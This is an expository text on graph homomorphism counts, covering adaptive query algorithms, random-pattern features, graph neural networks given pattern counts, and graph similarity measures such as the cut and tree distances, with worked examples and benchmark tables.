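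For some properties, exact homomorphism counts are no more useful than knowing which counts are zero. Two relational structures, such as graphs or databases, are homomorphically equivalent if each has a homomorphism into the other. *When Do Homomorphism Counts Help in Query Algorithms?* (2024) considers properties that never differ between homomorphically equivalent structures. It proves that if finitely many counts decide such a property, then so does checking which of finitely many patterns have a homomorphism into the structure. Among these properties, the ones that can be decided this way are exactly those that first-order logic can define.

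### Choosing the next pattern from earlier counts

The limits change if we can choose each pattern after seeing the previous counts, because two counts then determine all the degrees. The first, from a single vertex, gives n. The second uses a star with about n log n vertices, which is large enough that any vertex contributes more to the count than all vertices of lower degree combined.

In the triangle with a tail, n = 5, and a star with six leaves is large enough. Its count is 922, which is the sum of the sixth powers of the degrees. The possible degrees are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, with sixth powers 4096, 729, 64, 1 and 0. 4096 is larger than 922, 729 goes into 922 once and leaves 193, and 64 goes into 193 three times and leaves 1. The graph therefore has one vertex of degree 3, three of degree 2 and one of degree 1. These account for all five vertices, so none is isolated.

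Chen and colleagues prove that three counts determine the entire graph up to isomorphism. The main trick is to pack many counts into one. If a pattern consists of F₁ and r disjoint copies of F₂, its count is x · yʳ, where x and y are the counts of F₁ and F₂. For r at least as large as x, the prime factors of the product reveal both numbers. In the triangle with a tail, the edge has x = 10 homomorphisms and the path on three vertices has y = 22. With r = 25, the combined count is

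10 · 22²⁵ = 2²⁶ · 5 · 11²⁵.

If we divide each exponent by 25, the quotient is the exponent in y and the remainder is the exponent in x, so y = 2 · 11 and x = 2 · 5.

The trick fails if one of the counts is 0, because the product is then 0 regardless of the others. Chen and colleagues therefore pack the bipartite and non-bipartite patterns separately. Every bipartite pattern has a homomorphism into any host with an edge. For the non-bipartite patterns, they use only those that map into a certain odd cycle whose length is at least the number of vertices in the host. These patterns map into every non-bipartite host with that many vertices, and a theorem of Lovász about products shows that they are enough. Together with the vertex count, the two packed patterns give three counts in total.

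Two counts are not enough to decide whether a graph is a cycle, even if the second pattern is chosen after seeing the first count. If the first pattern has at most five vertices, it has the same number of homomorphisms into an 18-cycle, three six-cycles and two nine-cycles, because each of its components is too small to wrap around any of these cycles. The second pattern is therefore the same for all three graphs. If it is not bipartite, its count is 0 for both the 18-cycle and the three six-cycles. If it is bipartite, it has the same count for the 18-cycle and the two nine-cycles, since the 18-cycle is the product of a nine-cycle and an edge. In both cases, the 18-cycle has the same two counts as a graph that is not a cycle. The same argument works for larger first patterns if the cycles are longer.

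The three-count method saves queries but not time, because the packed patterns are enormous. Chen and colleagues conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can reconstruct a graph from its counts, however many it requests. *Adaptive Query Algorithms for Relational Structures Based on Homomorphism Counts* (ten Cate, Kolaitis and Kristjánsson, 2025) compares such methods for relational structures in general. Three counts suffice for graphs, but *Expressive Power of Homomorphism Query Algorithms* (Kristjánsson, 2025) shows that for some classes of structures no fixed number is enough, even if each pattern may depend on the earlier counts.

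### Random patterns

Machine learning usually needs the same list of features for every graph, which rules out choosing patterns separately for each one. Welke and colleagues draw one random sample of patterns and use it for all graphs. Suppose the hosts have at most n vertices and every pattern with at most n vertices has a positive probability. If two hosts are not isomorphic, some pattern has different counts in them, so a random pattern separates them with some probability p > 0. The chance that ℓ independent patterns all fail is (1 − p)^ℓ, which tends to 0 as ℓ grows. They call such a representation complete in expectation, because the average over all patterns differs for any two non-isomorphic graphs. Isomorphic graphs always receive the same features, whereas random vertex identifiers can produce different outputs for the same graph.

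Patterns of high treewidth must be rare to keep the expected running time low. No single distribution over all patterns gives polynomial expected time for hosts of every size, because any pattern of treewidth k with probability q adds a term of order q · nᵏ⁺¹, and k can be arbitrarily large. For hosts with at most n vertices, Welke and colleagues draw a bound k on the treewidth from a Poisson distribution with mean (1 + d log n)/n, then a random maximal graph of treewidth k, and finally a random subgraph of it. The average of nᵏ⁺¹ is then at most a constant times nᵈ⁺¹, so the expected time is polynomial. If we sample only patterns of treewidth at most some fixed k, the features match k-WL in expectation, and a single distribution gives expected time of order nᵏ⁺¹ for hosts of every size.

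The guarantee can be weak because p can be tiny. With n = 100 and d = 3, the mean of the Poisson distribution is about 0.15, and the bound reaches 3 in only about one draw in 2,000. Separating two graphs that 2-WL does not distinguish will usually take thousands of draws from this distribution. Welke and colleagues show that on the order of n² patterns separate all pairs of graphs with at most n vertices, but they treat p as a constant in that estimate.

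In their experiments, they sampled 50 patterns and trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the counts. Each class consisted of copies of one graph, so the classifier had to recognise graphs up to isomorphism. The table gives the accuracy on two collections, along with the results for two fixed lists of patterns.

| Features | CSL (10 classes) | PAULUS25 (14 classes) |
|---|---|---|
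| Counts from small trees | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Counts from cycles up to length 8 | 100.0% | 7.1% |
| Counts from 50 random patterns | 37.7% | 100.0% |

The trees do no better than guessing because colour refinement does not distinguish the graphs in either collection. PAULUS25 consists of strongly regular graphs, which 2-WL cannot tell apart, just as it cannot tell the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph. Cycles fail on these graphs because they have treewidth 2, whereas some of the random patterns have larger treewidth. On CSL, a short list of cycles chosen for the purpose does much better than random patterns, and even 200 random patterns reach only 48.8%.

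Welke (2024), in *Expressive Graph Embeddings via Homomorphism Counts*, considers 20 to 100 patterns realistic and suggests estimating the counts instead of computing them exactly. The simplest estimate draws random maps from the pattern to the host and records how many are homomorphisms, but in sparse hosts almost none are. Even from the house to the triangle with a tail, only 22 of the 3125 maps are homomorphisms. Estimates also lose the advantage that exact counts have over random identifiers, since two isomorphic graphs can receive different features and agree only on average.

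## Does giving a network pattern counts as input help?

Counting a small pattern in a molecule takes a fraction of a second, so one can do it once per graph, before training, and give the network the result. In *Graph Neural Networks with Local Graph Parameters*, Barceló and colleagues take a finite list of patterns, each with one vertex marked as its root. For each pattern P and each vertex v of the host graph G, they compute hom(P, G, v), the number of homomorphisms from P to G that send the root to v, and append it to v's starting vector. A standard message-passing network then runs on these longer vectors, still passing messages only along edges.

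If the triangle is the only pattern in the list, every vertex of the six-cycle starts with 0 and every vertex of the two triangles starts with 2, so the inputs for the two graphs differ before the first layer runs.

### Trees with patterns glued on

The network is now as powerful as colour refinement that starts with the counts as colours. Barceló and colleagues prove that this test gives two vertices the same colour exactly when they have equal homomorphism counts from all pattern trees. A pattern tree is a rooted tree in which any number of copies of the listed patterns may hang off each vertex, attached by their roots. The recursion for rooted trees gets one more factor,

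hom(T, G, v) = ∏ⱼ hom(Pⱼ, G, v) · ∏ᵢ Σᵤ hom(Tᵢ, G, u),

where the first product runs over the patterns attached to the root and the rest is as before. The new factors are already in v's starting vector.

Given the triangle counts t(v) as input, the network can count two triangles linked by an edge by summing t(u) · t(v) over all ordered adjacent pairs, as the derivative network does. In the triangle with a tail, t is 2 at a, b and c and 0 at d and e. The six ordered pairs within the triangle contribute 4 each and the other pairs contribute 0, so the count is 24.

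A network given triangle counts as input still cannot count four-cycles with one diagonal. The two 16-vertex circular graphs used in the comparison with EB-1WL have different counts of this pattern, but all their vertices have the same degree and triangle count, so the network gives them equal vectors in every layer.

These networks do not fit into the WL hierarchy. A network with counts from the complete graph on four vertices separates the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph, which 2-WL cannot do. But no finite list of patterns gives a network the full power of 2-WL. If the patterns have at most m vertices, where m ≥ 2, no homomorphism from them covers a whole cycle of length m + 1. All vertices of a cycle of length 2m + 2 and of two cycles of length m + 1 then have the same counts, so the network cannot separate these graphs, but 2-WL can.

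Some patterns add no power. Two triangles that share a vertex v, rooted at v, have the count t(v)², where t(v) is the count of the triangle rooted at v, so they add nothing to a list that contains the triangle. A pattern does add power if its treewidth is larger than that of every other pattern on the list. If the others have treewidth at most k, for some k ≥ 1, a network given their counts cannot distinguish any graphs that k-WL cannot, but by Neuen's theorem some k-WL-equivalent graphs differ in the count of the new pattern.

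### One weighted sum or several terms

Bouritsas and colleagues had earlier given the network the numbers of copies of a pattern instead of its homomorphism counts. Jin, Bronstein and colleagues (2024) show in *Homomorphism Counts for Graph Neural Networks* that neither choice is better in general and that a third is better than both. The number of copies is a weighted sum of homomorphism counts from the graphs in the pattern's spasm, and the third choice is to give the network each of these counts separately.

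For the five-cycle, the spasm formula is

copies = hom(five-cycle) / 10 − hom(triangle with a pendant edge) / 2 + hom(triangle) / 2.

The table shows its results on two pairs of graphs. Colour refinement cannot distinguish the graphs in either pair, because every vertex has degree 2 and both graphs in a pair have the same number of vertices.

| Count | Six-cycle | Two triangles | Three five-cycles | Triangle and twelve-cycle |
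|---|---|---|---|---|
| hom(five-cycle) | 0 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| hom(triangle with a pendant edge) | 0 | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| hom(triangle) | 0 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Copies of the five-cycle | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The number of copies of the five-cycle does not distinguish the first pair. For the two triangles, the terms 60 / 10, −24 / 2 and 12 / 2 add up to 0, and the other graph also gets 0, although each term on its own distinguishes the pair. The number of copies does distinguish the second pair, but the total number of homomorphisms from the five-cycle does not. A network that receives the three terms separately distinguishes both pairs.

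Jin and colleagues prove that, for every combination Γ of homomorphism counts from connected patterns, a k-WL network given the separate terms can express everything it can express given Γ. It can express strictly more if there are at least two terms that it still cannot compute when given Γ. The condition is necessary, because a network missing only one term can recover it by subtracting the others from Γ. This happens with the four-cycle. Its spasm contains only itself, the path on three vertices and the edge, and a standard network can compute the counts from the last two.

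The proof takes two missing terms and, for each, a pair of k-WL-equivalent graphs on which the term differs. If Γ agrees on one of the pairs, that pair is the example we need. Otherwise, we can order the graphs in each pair so that Γ is larger by δ on the first graph than on the second in one pair, and smaller by η in the other. Since the patterns are connected, Γ is additive over disjoint unions, so η copies of the first pair together with δ copies of the second give two graphs with equal Γ. If the differences in the missing terms also cancel, we can replace each graph in the first pair with a product of copies of itself. This raises its homomorphism counts to higher powers, and the differences cannot cancel for every power.

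At a single vertex, one also has to keep track of where the root goes. For the four-cycle, merging the root with the opposite vertex gives a three-vertex path rooted in the middle, and merging the other two vertices gives the same path rooted at one end. The number of one-to-one homomorphisms that send the root to v is therefore

hom(four-cycle, G, v) − deg(v)² − Σ deg(u) + deg(v),

where the sum runs over the neighbours u of v. At vertex c of the triangle with a tail, this is 12 − 9 − 6 + 3 = 0, which is right because the graph contains no four-cycle. With only one of the two rooted paths, the formula would fail.

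### Gains on molecules

Jin and colleagues tested the idea on 12,000 molecules from ZINC, with about 23 atoms each, where the task is to predict a form of solubility. They gave each of four networks information about cycles of length 3 to 8. The GAT, or graph attention network, averages over neighbours using learned weights. BasePlanE can distinguish any two non-isomorphic planar graphs. The table gives the mean absolute error without bond types.

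| Input | GAT | GCN | GIN | BasePlanE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counts | 0.457 | 0.417 | 0.294 | 0.124 |
| Homomorphisms from the cycles | 0.269 | 0.254 | 0.208 | 0.106 |
| Copies of the cycles | 0.210 | 0.206 | 0.147 | 0.108 |
| Separate terms, one root each | 0.155 | 0.166 | 0.158 | 0.104 |
| Separate terms, all roots | 0.147 | 0.165 | 0.146 | 0.100 |

Computing all 118 rooted terms took 19 minutes on 48 processor cores, once for the whole dataset.

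For GIN, the separate homomorphism counts did no better than the numbers of copies (0.146 against 0.147), so the extra power that the theorem guarantees apparently did not help on this task. GAT and GCN gained more because they are weaker than colour refinement and the spasm contains trees, whose homomorphism counts GIN can compute by itself.

The improvement in the BasePlanE column is harder to explain by distinguishing power. BasePlanE could already tell the molecules in ZINC apart, since they are all planar, yet the counts still lowered its error by about a fifth. A network that can distinguish graphs does not necessarily learn the useful quantity from a limited number of examples, and a ready-made ring count supplies that quantity directly.

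One can object that the experimenters also supplied the useful quantity. Rings matter in chemistry, and Jin and colleagues stopped at length 8 because Bouritsas and colleagues had found that this limit worked best on ZINC. Some of the improvement therefore comes from what people already knew about the task and the dataset.

### Counts without a hand-picked pattern

A partial answer is to use all small patterns. The homomorphism counts from all connected graphs with at most r vertices determine how many sets of r vertices induce a subgraph with any given property. For r = 5, there are 30 such graphs with at least one edge. Jin and colleagues used these 30 graphs on two datasets and the spasm of a path on a third.

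| Data | Measure | Network | Without counts | With counts | Patterns | Time to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9, 130,831 molecules | Error for the dipole moment | R-GCN | 3.21 | 2.29 | 30 small graphs and the six-cycle | 44 minutes, 48 cores |
| COLLAB, one graph with 235,868 scientists | Share of true links ranked in the top 50 | GCN | 46.1% | 50.4% | Spasm of the six-vertex path | 3 hours, 20 cores |
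| BREC, 400 pairs of graphs | Pairs distinguished | PPGN | 233 | 305 | 30 small graphs | 54 minutes, 48 cores |

On QM9, the counts lowered the error for all 13 chemical properties. R-GCN, which uses separate weights for each type of bond, received the counts only as a single list for the whole molecule, after its last layer. Training it on one property took about five hours.

On QM9, adding pattern counts cut the error for one vibrational energy from 17.40 to 3.03. But a last layer that connects every atom to every other, without any pattern counts, cut it to 5.81, and the two changes together gave 2.86. Much of the improvement for this property therefore came from giving a weak baseline information about the whole molecule. For the dipole moment, the extra layer alone reduced the error only to 2.91, so most of the improvement came from the counts.

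Counts can become huge on large graphs, which caused problems on COLLAB. With raw counts fed through a small network, GAT did worse than with no counts. Counts helped only after Jin and colleagues converted each one into a few sine and cosine values, which keeps the numbers in a fixed range. Counts from complete graphs, the usual choice for social networks, helped less than counts from the paths.

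The baseline on BREC is PPGN, a network modelled on 2-WL. Most of its gain from adding the counts came on the regular pairs, where it went from distinguishing 50 of the 140 pairs to 120, because four of the small graphs counted contain the complete graph on four vertices. A plain GIN with the same counts distinguished 276 pairs in total, slightly more than the 270 that 2-WL distinguishes, but none of the 100 CFI pairs.

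### Encodings for transformers

Pattern counts are even more useful to networks that do not use the edges in their updates. In a graph transformer, each vertex takes a weighted average over all vertices, with weights computed from the vertices' vectors, so the starting vectors have to describe the graph's structure. A common choice is to give each vertex the return probabilities of random walks that start there.

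*Homomorphism Counts as Structural Encodings for Graph Learning* shows that the return probabilities of random walks are weighted homomorphism counts. Suppose each host vertex has weight 1/deg, and each homomorphism is weighted by the product, over the pattern's vertices, of the weights of the host vertices they map to. Then the weighted count of the rooted cycle of length i at v is the probability that a random walk from v is back at v after i steps, because a walk leaves each vertex along a given edge with probability 1/deg. In the triangle with a tail, two closed walks of three steps start at a, each with probability 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/3, so the three-step return probability at a is 1/6.

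Return probabilities never distinguish more graphs than 2-WL. They are the same at every vertex of the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, while homomorphism counts of the graphs in the eight-cycle's spasm distinguish the two. Return probabilities can also fail to distinguish vertices that colour refinement distinguishes. The paper gives an example from ZINC in which two pairs of atoms in different chemical groups have the same return probabilities for every number of steps.

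The next table compares encodings in GPS, a network that combines a transformer with message passing. The first two columns are mean absolute errors on molecules, this time with bond types, and the third is accuracy on images converted into graphs.

| Encoding | ZINC | PCQM4Mv2 subset | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.1355 | 71.5% |
| Eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix | 0.116 | 0.1201 | 72.3% |
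| Return probabilities | 0.070 | 0.1159 | 72.0% |
| Homomorphism counts | 0.062 | 0.1133 | 73.5% |

The counts came from the spasms of the seven-cycle and the eight-cycle on ZINC and from small connected graphs on the other two datasets. Computing them took 0.03 to 0.08 seconds per graph, while one training run took 15 to 30 hours. The counts' margins over other encodings are modest. On PCQM4Mv2, a refined version of the eigenvector encoding reached an error of 0.1144, which differs from the result with counts by less than the spread between runs. On QM9, the counts gave a lower error than return probabilities for ten of the 13 properties, but most of the differences were smaller than the spread.

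GRIT is a transformer designed around random-walk probabilities. Replacing these with homomorphism counts lowered its ZINC error from 0.059 to 0.056, the best result on that benchmark when the paper appeared. The counts also lowered the error of a GIN with one extra vertex connected to all others, from 0.151 to 0.068. So with good inputs, a message-passing network that needs little compute came close to the transformers.

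### Counting inside the layers

All these methods count first and learn afterwards. Maehara and NT (2024), in *Deep Homomorphism Networks*, put the counting into the layers. For a pattern F with root r, such a layer gives the vertex v the value

Σ ∏ₓ μₓ( vector of h(x) ),

where the sum runs over all homomorphisms h from F to the host with h(r) = v, and the product over the vertices x of F. Each μₓ is a small trained network. If every μₓ is constantly 1, the value is the ordinary count. If F is a single edge, the layer passes messages between neighbours as usual.

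Each pattern vertex contributes one factor, so the procedure that counts bag by bag over a tree decomposition still works with weights in its tables. A layer therefore has the same time complexity as counting the pattern. Unlike counts computed beforehand, the layer's values depend on the trained weights, so they must be recomputed at every training step.

Any network with finitely many counts in its input is a special case. ten Cate and colleagues proved in 2026 that the converse fails. Their example is the sun property, which a vertex has if it lies on a six-cycle whose vertices all have a neighbour of degree 1. A deep homomorphism network can detect it in three layers:

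1. The edge pattern gives every vertex its degree.
2. The edge pattern marks every vertex that has a neighbour of degree 1.
3. The six-cycle pattern counts the maps that use only marked vertices. The folded versions of the six-cycle, restricted to marked vertices in the same way, remove the maps that are not one-to-one.

A network with precomputed counts receives the six-cycle counts before any vertices are marked. Message passing can then identify the marked vertices, but it cannot trace cycles. Adding the six-cycle with six pendant edges to the list of patterns does not help, because a homomorphism can send a pendant vertex to any neighbour of the image of its cycle vertex, whatever that neighbour's degree. The proof uses the result of Chen, Liu and colleagues that finitely many homomorphism counts cannot detect isolated vertices, and it holds even if the network can also aggregate over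 the whole graph.

The theorem is about a single network that is used on hosts of every size. For hosts with at most n vertices, the rooted counts from all patterns with at most n vertices determine the host and the position of v in it, so a long enough list of patterns would suffice in principle.

ten Cate and colleagues also trained networks on 1,200 vertices, half of which had the sun property. The deep homomorphism network reached an F1 score of 1.00, the maximum of this measure of accuracy. GIN reached 0.88 with homomorphism counts and 0.68 without them. The objection about hand-picked patterns is at its strongest here, since the deep network's patterns were the six-cycle, which defines the property, and the edge. In a second test, which concerned a property of directed graphs, they used 13 patterns to reduce this bias. The deep network scored 0.98, but a GIN without any counts scored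 0.94, probably because degrees and similar numbers already gave the answer for most vertices of this simple dataset. They name a principled way to choose patterns as a task for future work.

The extra power also makes the networks harder to analyse. No algorithm can decide, for every deep homomorphism network with sum aggregation, whether some graph has a vertex that the network accepts. Such an algorithm does exist for comparable message-passing networks.

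### When more power hurts

A network that can tell more graphs apart can also fit more accidental differences between its training graphs. *Generalization of Graph Neural Networks through the Lens of Homomorphism* (2024) used homomorphisms to bound the gap between training and test error. Maskey and colleagues later studied how this gap depends on expressive power. In their cycle test, described earlier, moderately powerful models did best, including a standard network with cycle counts in its input.

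They then took three real datasets and replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, leaving the graphs unchanged. The training loss still fell to zero, so the network could memorise arbitrary labels, but the test error rose sharply. A network that can separate the training graphs therefore does not necessarily predict well on new graphs.

Maskey and colleagues bound the gap between training and test error by two terms. One grows with the network's width, the size of its weights and the largest degree in the graphs. The other grows with the distance from the test graphs to the nearest training graphs, measured by the structure the network takes into account. If the labels depend only on triangles, adding eight-cycle counts gives the network more weights to fit and may put a test graph far from a training graph with matching triangles. If the labels do depend on eight-cycles, the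 same counts put graphs with similar labels closer together.

The bound is an upper limit, so a large value does not prove that a network will do badly. In one specific setting, however, the best network has been shown to be exactly as expressive as the link between structure and labels requires. The ZINC results fit this, since GIN gained a great deal from ring counts and nothing more from the separate terms.

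## Can homomorphism counts measure how similar two graphs are?

Maskey and colleagues' bound on test error depends on how far the test graphs are from the training graphs. WL-equivalence gives no such distance, because two graphs are either equivalent or not. Colour refinement does not distinguish the six-cycle from two triangles, but it does if we add one edge to the six-cycle. It also distinguishes two triangles from the complete graph on six vertices, and the result doesn't show which pair is more similar. Homomorphism counts are numbers, so they can be close without being equal.

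### Edit distance and kernels

The edit distance between two graphs is the number of vertices and edges one has to delete or add to turn one into the other. Dell and colleagues object that it is very hard to compute and that graphs with a small edit distance can differ a lot in structure. For example, a single edit can disconnect a graph by deleting the only edge between two large groups of vertices.

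Similar graphs can also have a large edit distance. Take two random graphs on n vertices in which each pair is adjacent with probability 1/2. However we match their vertices, about half of the pairs are adjacent in one graph but not in the other, so the edit distance is about n²/4. Yet both graphs contain nearly the same number of triangles, four-cycles and any other small pattern, relative to their size.

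Dell and colleagues suggest treating a graph's homomorphism counts as a vector, scaling the entries suitably and measuring the distance between the vectors of two graphs. Any inner product of these vectors is also a graph kernel, which is a function of two graphs that equals the inner product of vectors describing them. Some learning methods, such as support vector machines, need only a kernel as input.

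The Weisfeiler–Leman subtree kernel compares two graphs by their colour counts. For each round of colour refinement and each colour, it multiplies the numbers of vertices with that colour in the two graphs, then adds up all the products. For graphs up to a fixed size, the colour counts are linear combinations of homomorphism counts from trees, so the kernel also compares these tree counts, with particular weights.

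For the triangle with a tail and the four-cycle with a tail, round 0 contributes 5 · 5 = 25, because all vertices have the same colour. Round 1 contributes 1 + 9 + 1 = 11, because each graph has one vertex of degree 3, three of degree 2 and one of degree 1. In round 2, the graphs share only the colour of vertices with neighbours of degrees 3 and 2, which occurs twice in each graph and contributes 4. The kernel of the two graphs is therefore 40. The kernel of either graph with itself is 43, so the normalised similarity is 40/43, or about 0.93.

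The kernel treats any two different colours as equally different, which makes it sensitive to small changes when there are many rounds. Suppose we add an edge between two opposite vertices of a cycle of length 1000. After three rounds, only 10 vertices have colours that do not occur in the plain cycle. From round 251 on, the two graphs have no colour in common.

### Homomorphism densities

Raw counts are also a poor basis for comparing graphs of different sizes. The path on four vertices has 2 homomorphisms into a single edge and 20,000 into the complete bipartite graph with 10 vertices on each side. Both target graphs have the same structure, with two equal groups of vertices, all possible edges between them and none inside.

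The homomorphism density of a pattern F with f vertices in a graph G with n vertices is

t(F, G) = hom(F, G) / nᶠ.

The denominator is the number of maps from the vertices of F to those of G, so t(F, G) is the probability that a random map is a homomorphism. In the triangle with a tail, the edge has density 10/25 = 0.4 and the triangle has density 6/125 = 0.048.

An edge and a complete bipartite graph with m vertices on each side have the same homomorphism density for every pattern F. If F is connected and bipartite with f vertices, there are two ways to map its sides to the sides of the host graph, and each vertex then has m possible images. The density is 2mᶠ / (2m)ᶠ = 2¹⁻ᶠ, which does not depend on m. If F is not bipartite, the density is 0 in both graphs. If F is disconnected, its density is the product of the densities of its components.

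More generally, replacing every vertex of G with m copies gives a graph called a blow-up of G. This multiplies both hom(F, G) and the number of all maps by mᶠ, so the densities stay the same. Densities therefore do not determine the size of a graph. But if two graphs have the same number of vertices and equal densities for all patterns, they also have equal counts, so they are isomorphic by Lovász's theorem.

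Enlarging a graph in other ways does change the densities. One triangle has edge density 6/9, while two disjoint triangles have edge density 12/36, because half of the 36 ordered pairs of vertices lie in different triangles.

### The cut distance

Densities correspond to the cut distance, which Frieze and Kannan introduced. Suppose G and H have n vertices each, and we lay H over G so that each vertex of H lies on a different vertex of G. For any two sets S and T of vertices, we compare the number of pairs (s, t), with s in S and t in T, that are adjacent in G with the number adjacent in H. The largest difference over all S and T, divided by n², measures how badly the graphs fit. The cut distance is the smallest such value over all ways of laying H over G. We may also split a vertex into parts and lay them over different vertices, which lets us compare graphs of different sizes. The cut distance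 between a graph and any of its blow-ups is 0.

One edge accounts for two ordered pairs of vertices, so adding or deleting it changes the cut distance by at most 2/n². The cut distance between the cycle of length 1000 and the same cycle with one extra edge is therefore at most 0.000002.

The counting lemma of Lovász and Szegedy bounds the difference in densities. If F has e edges, then

| t(F, G) − t(F, H) | ≤ e · (cut distance between G and H).

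To see why, let F be a triangle with vertices x, y and z, and replace the host G with H for one edge of F at a time. Start with the edge xy. For each image of z, the possible images of x form a set S and those of y form a set T, so the number of ways to place x and y changes by at most n² times the cut distance. The same bound holds for each of the other two edges, and the same argument works for every pattern.

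The lemma also gives lower bounds on the cut distance. The triangle has density 0 in the six-cycle and 12/216 = 1/18 in the two triangles, so the cut distance between these graphs is at least 1/54.

Borgs, Chayes, Lovász, Sós and Vesztergombi proved a converse. As Böker (2021) states it in *Graph Similarity and Homomorphism Densities*, if two graphs' densities differ by at most 2 to the power −k² for every pattern with k vertices, then their cut distance is at most 50/√(log k). This bound is useless for actual computations because the cut distance never exceeds 1, and the bound is below 1 only if k has more than 750 digits. But the bound tends to 0 as k grows, so two graphs with nearly equal densities for enough patterns are close in the cut distance.

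A sequence of graphs converges if the density of every pattern converges. By the two lemmas, this happens exactly when the cut distances between later and later members of the sequence tend to 0. For example, random graphs with edge probability 1/2 converge as they grow, and the density of a pattern with e edges tends to 2⁻ᵉ.

No finite graph has exactly these densities. The limit is a graphon, a symmetric function W that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of points x and y in the interval from 0 to 1. It is like an adjacency matrix with infinitely many rows and columns. For the random graphs, W is 1/2 everywhere. For complete balanced bipartite graphs, W is 1 if x and y lie in different halves of the interval and 0 otherwise. Lovász and Szegedy proved that every sequence of graphs has a subsequence that converges to a graphon.

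### The tree distance

For trees, the corresponding distance measures how far two graphs are from being fractionally isomorphic. Böker's tree distance between two graphs with n vertices and adjacency matrices A and B is the smallest value of

‖AX − XB‖ / n²

over all nonnegative matrices X whose rows and columns add up to 1. Here ‖M‖ is the cut norm, the largest absolute value we can get by choosing some rows and some columns of M and adding up the entries where they cross. For graphs of different sizes, Böker changes the row and column sums and rescales A and B.

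The tree distance between two graphs is at most their cut distance. It is at least the difference between their edge densities, because the entries of AX − XB always add up to the difference between their numbers of homomorphisms from the edge. These bounds determine some distances exactly. For example, adding an edge to the six-cycle gives a graph at cut distance at most 2/36 from the six-cycle. The six-cycle is at tree distance 0 from the two triangles, so the new graph is at tree distance at most 2/36 from the two triangles. The edge densities of the new graph and the two triangles are 14/36 and 12/36, so the tree distance between them is exactly 1/18.

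If every vertex of G has degree d and every vertex of H has degree d′, we can take a matrix X with equal entries, and the tree distance is then the difference between d/n and d′/n′, where n and n′ are the numbers of vertices. The tree distance can therefore be close to 0 when the cut distance is not. For example, in a large random graph with edge probability 1/2, nearly all vertices have degree close to n/2, as in a complete balanced bipartite graph on n vertices. Their tree distance tends to 0 as n grows, and every tree with e edges has density close to 2⁻ᵉ in both. But the triangle has density about 1/8 in the random graph and 0 in the bipartite graph, so their cut distance stays above about 1/24.

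Böker proved that the tree distance corresponds to tree densities in the way that the cut distance corresponds to all densities.

- For every tree T and every ε > 0, there is an η > 0 such that two graphs at tree distance at most η have densities of T that differ by at most ε.
- For every ε > 0, there are k and η > 0 such that two graphs whose densities differ by at most η for every tree with at most k vertices are at tree distance at most ε.

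The proof is by contradiction. If the first statement were false, there would be pairs of graphs whose tree distances tend to 0 while the densities of some tree T always differ by more than ε. By the theorem of Lovász and Szegedy, we can choose these pairs so that both sequences converge, to graphons U and W at tree distance 0. *Fractional Isomorphism of Graphons* (Grebík and Rocha, 2019) proves that U and W then have the same density for every tree. But the densities of T also converge, so they differ by at least ε in the limit, which is a contradiction. The proof of the second statement is similar. The argument needs graphons because the limit of a sequence of graphs need not be a graph. It does not show how small η has to be.

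The densities of a path with ℓ edges in two graphs differ by at most ℓ times the tree distance. The path's count is the sum of all entries of Aˡ. Multiplying Aˡ by X does not change this sum, because the rows of X add up to 1. We can then move X past one factor A at a time, turning each A into a B. Each of these ℓ moves changes the density by at most ‖AX − XB‖ / n². Böker thought it conceivable that the same bound holds for every tree, with the number of its edges as the factor, but did not prove it.

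### Colours that are nearly equal

We can also compare two graphs by running colour refinement to the end on each, but this gives a different distance from the tree distance. We merge each colour class into one vertex, weight it by the size of the class, and weight each edge by the share of possible edges that exist between the two classes. The cut distance between the merged graphs is 0 exactly when the tree distance between the original graphs is 0, but Böker shows that it can be large when the tree distance is tiny.

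Suppose a graph has three groups of n vertices each, with edges only between different groups. Each vertex in the first pair of groups has n neighbours in the other group of that pair. The corresponding number is n − 1 for the second pair and n − 2 for the third. For large n, this graph is almost a blow-up of a triangle, so its tree distance to the triangle tends to 0. But colour refinement gives the three groups different colours because their degrees differ slightly, while all vertices of the triangle get the same colour. Merging vertices of the same colour therefore reduces the first graph to three vertices and the triangle to one, and the cut distance between the merged graphs is always at least 2/27.

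*Fine-grained Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (Böker, Levie and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by measuring how different two colours are. After one round, the colour of a vertex is its degree divided by n, and the distance between two colours is the difference between these numbers. After each later round, a colour is a collection of the neighbours' previous colours, each with weight 1/n. To compare two colours, we pair up as many neighbours as possible, choosing the pairing with the smallest sum of distances between paired colours. We then divide this sum by n and add 1/n for each neighbour left over. The distance between two graphs is the smallest average distance between the colours of matched vertices, over all ways to match the vertices. If the graphs have different sizes, we can split vertices as in the cut distance.

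After two rounds, for example, vertex d of the triangle with a tail has neighbours of degrees 3 and 1, and vertex r of the four-cycle with a tail has two neighbours of degree 2. Pairing these neighbours gives a distance of 1/5 · (1/5 + 1/5) = 2/25 between d and r. The distance between c and p is 1/25, as is the distance between e and t, while a and b have the same colours as q and s. The average over the five pairs is 4/125 = 0.032.

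### Closeness of network outputs

The main theorem of Böker and colleagues states that for any two graphs, four kinds of closeness imply one another:

- the graphs are close in the colour distance just described
- they are close in the tree distance
- all trees up to some size have similar densities in them
- all message-passing networks up to some depth and some bound on their sensitivity give similar outputs on them.

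A network's sensitivity is its Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much the output can change relative to the change in the input. The sizes of the graphs do not affect how close they must be in one sense to be close in another. The networks must divide every sum over neighbours, and the final sum over all vertices, by n, the number of vertices.

In one direction, a network's outputs on two graphs differ by at most a constant times the colour distance between the graphs, where the constant depends only on the network. Adding one edge to a large regular graph therefore hardly changes the output, even though the vertices no longer all have the same degree. This means that no fixed network of this kind can decide, for graphs of every size, whether all vertices have the same degree.

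The proof of the other direction again uses contradiction and convergent subsequences. It needs many networks at once because a single network may give nearly the same output for two graphs that are far apart. Sverdlov's thesis *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) includes work on FSW-GNN, a network as powerful as colour refinement and bi-Lipschitz, meaning that the distance between two outputs is bounded above and below by fixed positive multiples of the distance between the inputs.

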